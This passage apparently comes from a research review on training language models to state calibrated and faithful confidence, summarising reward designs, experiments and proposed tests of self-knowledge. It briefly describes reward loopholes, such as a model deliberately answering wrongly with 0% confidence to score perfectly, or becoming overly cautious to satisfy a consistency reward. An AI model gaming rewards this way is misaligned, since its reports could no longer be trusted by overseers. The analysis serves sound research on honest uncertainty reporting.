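The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. That expected reward is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. If the chance is 20%, stating 20% earns only 0.04 on average.

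Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can't replace the Brier penalty because its penalties have no limit. With it, a model that honestly reported a 50% chance of being correct would receive about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would receive for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

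Training on this reward amounts to training on all of Kalai and colleagues' thresholds at once. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, gives 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t points for a wrong one, which is the same ratio of penalty to reward as theirs. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the calibration reward.

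Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC2, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC2, unfamiliar |
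|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and nearly removed the calibration error there. On unfamiliar questions, the usual reward made calibration worse than it had been before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the error. The remaining error of 0.21 is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

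Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence overall. A constant forecast of 62% would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, and the trained model's score of 0.21 was only a tenth better. The reward mattered more than the prompt. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Wang and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with the same reward on mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC2 did not rise, so the model's reports separated right from wrong answers no better than before. They attribute the lack of improvement to the narrow range of numbers the model used before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. If a model states 40% in one reply out of 100 and 95% in the rest, only about 8% of batches of eight replies to a question will include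 a 40%.

Their remedy is to train the model on examples first. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The examples cover all confidence levels equally, and the model learns the reasoning only from right answers. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and better separation with five reward methods.

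### Training for faithfulness

A developer may instead want stated confidence to match internal confidence. The easiest method is to change the prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses instructions inspired by human metacognition and reports improvements in faithfulness of up to 61%. Human raters preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time over those produced with a basic request to express uncertainty.

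Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for faithfulness directly. The model writes several replies to a question and attaches a confidence number to every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from the agreement among sampled replies, and reward numbers close to that estimate. They also reward correctness, calibration and format to discourage the model from sacrificing them for faithfulness.

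The metacognitive feedback comes from asking the model how faithful it has just been. It predicts the share F′ of its sentences that had a faithful number, and the researchers compare this with the actual share F:

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

If a reply is more faithful than the average reply to the same question, training multiplies the credit for its faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose three of the four sentences in such a reply had faithful numbers, so F, the faithful share, is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and it gets double credit. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and it gets 1.75 times the credit.

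Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten sets of questions. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly faithful:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Trained without metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Trained with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Both trained models scored above Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even though those two had the MetaFaith prompt. The improvement held on mathematics and other tasks unlike the training questions. The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, comes from Qwen, where training without the feedback had made the model slightly less faithful. The gain for Llama was about 9%. Llama's internal confidence also matched its accuracy less well when it was trained with the feedback (Brier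 score 0.26) than without it (0.20).

Training can close the gap between stated and internal confidence by changing either one. If a model states 90% confidence when six of ten sampled answers agree, it could learn to state 60%, or its answers could become more uniform until nine agree. The second change would make the report faithful without improving the model's ability to assess its own state. The trained model's stated confidence closely followed its internal confidence across the range, so more uniform answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

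Liu and colleagues use a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rewrite the reply and turn the numbers into phrases such as "probably". This keeps the wording flexible, and human raters preferred it to the wording from an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons. But the second model chooses the words for the hedges in the final text.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Park and colleagues, whose yes-or-no test of self-knowledge reversed the order of two commercial models, also used it for training. The model answers a trivia question in one conversation and says in another whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies:

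| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, saying "yes" earns 2p on average and saying "no" always earns 1, so "yes" is the better reply when p is above 50%. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and then admitting ignorance, a strategy that a reward for self-knowledge alone would have encouraged.

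Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, the researchers used an evolution strategy. They made copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored every copy, and moved the parameters towards the changes that scored well. In five small open models, type-2 d′ rose from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, about the level of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English.

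The training also changed the answers. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, so its reports after training are about a somewhat different set of right and wrong answers.

### Training with noisy pictures

The models in the fog and darkness experiments stayed confident even when the images were hard to make out. Du, Wang and colleagues try to correct this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (CVPR 2026). For each of 1,936 training questions, they make a second copy of the picture with noise over the parts that matter. The model answers from both copies and gets a higher reward if it is more confident with the clean one. Another reward term adds its confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

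This trains internal confidence, which Du and colleagues calculate from token probabilities, so it does not show whether the model would also state a lower number when the picture is poor. The reward also has two weaknesses for calibration. First, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model's confidence is C, the further term is worth (2p − 1) × C on average. When p is 70%, this is 0.4 × C, which is highest at full confidence, so the term encourages certainty about any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Second, the comparison between the two pictures rewards a fall in confidence whether or not accuracy falls, even though mild fog had barely affected most models' accuracy.

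Du and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks. The gain comes from a larger system in which a second, expert model criticises answers and votes on them, so it is weak evidence of how much the training improved calibration.

### A failed attempt and a rescue

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, to report more informative confidence levels. He published the plan in advance, including the result that would make him stop. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with that target.

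The plan left out every question whose most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After training, AUROC2 on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the model still gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Under the published rule, this result meant stopping.

The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, including all 729 of the 2,000 questions that Gemma had got wrong on all ten attempts. Of the 1,107 questions left, 963 had a target of 95%. The model could fit these examples almost perfectly by stating 95% every time, which it was already doing.

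Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not planned. AUROC2 rose to 0.774, but it was only 0.501 in a control where he shuffled the targets among the questions. The improvement therefore depended on matching each question with its own target, and not just on practice with the format.

The rescued model stated one of only two confidence levels for nearly all its answers. It stated 95% for about half, of which 77% were right, and 5% for the other half, of which 22% were right. These levels separate right answers from wrong ones well but are too extreme at both ends. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the model may have become easier to judge partly because its answers had changed. Cacioli presents the result as exploratory because it rests on one model and one training run.

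Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency, the agreement among ten samples, into one statement. But the targets are based on how many of the samples are correct, which requires an answer key. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its samples would agree perfectly, but its target would be 5%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can learn to predict its accuracy, not that it can report how much its samples agree. It also doesn't show what the predictions are based on. Cacioli notes that the model may have learned surface features of the questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Training a separate predictor on the same targets, with only the questions as input, would show how well such features predict Gemma's accuracy.

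### What a trained report is evidence for

An untrained model's confidence may be accurate because the model has access to its own state. If a developer has trained the model for accuracy, the training itself explains the accuracy, so accurate confidence is weaker evidence of access. In an invented example, suppose a model with access would pass a calibration test 90% of the time and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. A pass then favours access by 3 to 1. If training raises the 30% to 85%, a pass favours access by only 1.06 to 1.

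Similarly, if a developer has rewarded a model for writing "I'm not sure", its verbal hedges are no better evidence of self-monitoring than the confident tone they replaced.

Damani and colleagues' results show how well an outside judge can assess a model's answers. They trained a separate classifier to judge the conventionally trained model's answers from the question and the written solution. On HotpotQA, the classifier's AUROC2 was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model trained to report its own confidence. On mathematics, the classifier scored higher than that model, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. In HotpotQA, an outside judge can also notice when paragraphs are missing and use that as a clue.

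The self-reports were clearly better on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC2 of 0.68 compared with 0.58 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers may benefit from the internal representations that produced them. They also suggest two explanations that don't require access to those representations: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, and it had to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improved during training. The classifier did neither, and it judged a different model's answers, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

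Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. They treat calibration as a form of introspective self-description and argue that training can teach it by rewarding a model when its description of its behaviour matches the behaviour. They warn that a model may earn this reward in a useless way, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and recommend also rewarding helpfulness.

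Some evidence supports their view. Probes found much more information about correctness inside Gemma than its stated confidence conveyed, and training could teach the model to use that information in its reports. Binder and colleagues' models also gained their advantage in predicting themselves only after training, so an ability that has to be trained can still depend on the model's own state.

What a model learns from this training probably depends on the questions. If their topic and wording reveal whether the model will answer correctly, it can earn nearly the full reward by learning those cues. A developer who wants reports based on the model's access to its own uncertainty, rather than good guesses from such cues, should therefore include many pairs of questions that look equally hard, where the model can answer only one question in each pair.

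### Tests that the training did not cover

New questions on familiar topics cannot show whether a model has learned more than which topics are hard, because knowing that is enough to do well on them. The same may be true of new languages and question formats. A better test is to finish the model's confidence training and then change what it knows.

Park and colleagues did something similar with invented facts. They taught models the facts from a set called FictionalQA, then trained them to judge what they know, using only ordinary trivia. The models also became better at judging whether they knew the invented facts, which is hard to explain by cues specific to trivia. But a model might still say "yes" because the names in a question are familiar, without checking whether it can recall the answer.

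A stricter version would make every name equally familiar. Researchers could invent 200 people and teach the model the birthplace of 100 and the occupation of the other 100. Before the model answers any questions about these people, they would ask it how likely it is to know each person's birthplace and occupation. A model that relies on names or on the type of question would give about the same confidence throughout. A model with access to what it has stored would be confident about the facts it had learned. If the researchers then taught that model the missing facts without more confidence training, its confidence in those facts should rise.

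As a control, researchers could have a second model predict the first model's successes, as in the earlier tests of introspective access. They could train two copies of one model on different facts, so that the copies differ in little else.

Researchers should also test a model trained on noisy pictures with fog, darkness and other kinds of damage. The model could pass all of these tests by recognising that a picture looks bad, so they should also disturb the image encoder's output while leaving the picture unchanged. A model that had learned only what damaged pictures usually look like would then have fewer cues to use, especially if the disturbance does not resemble the effect of visible damage.
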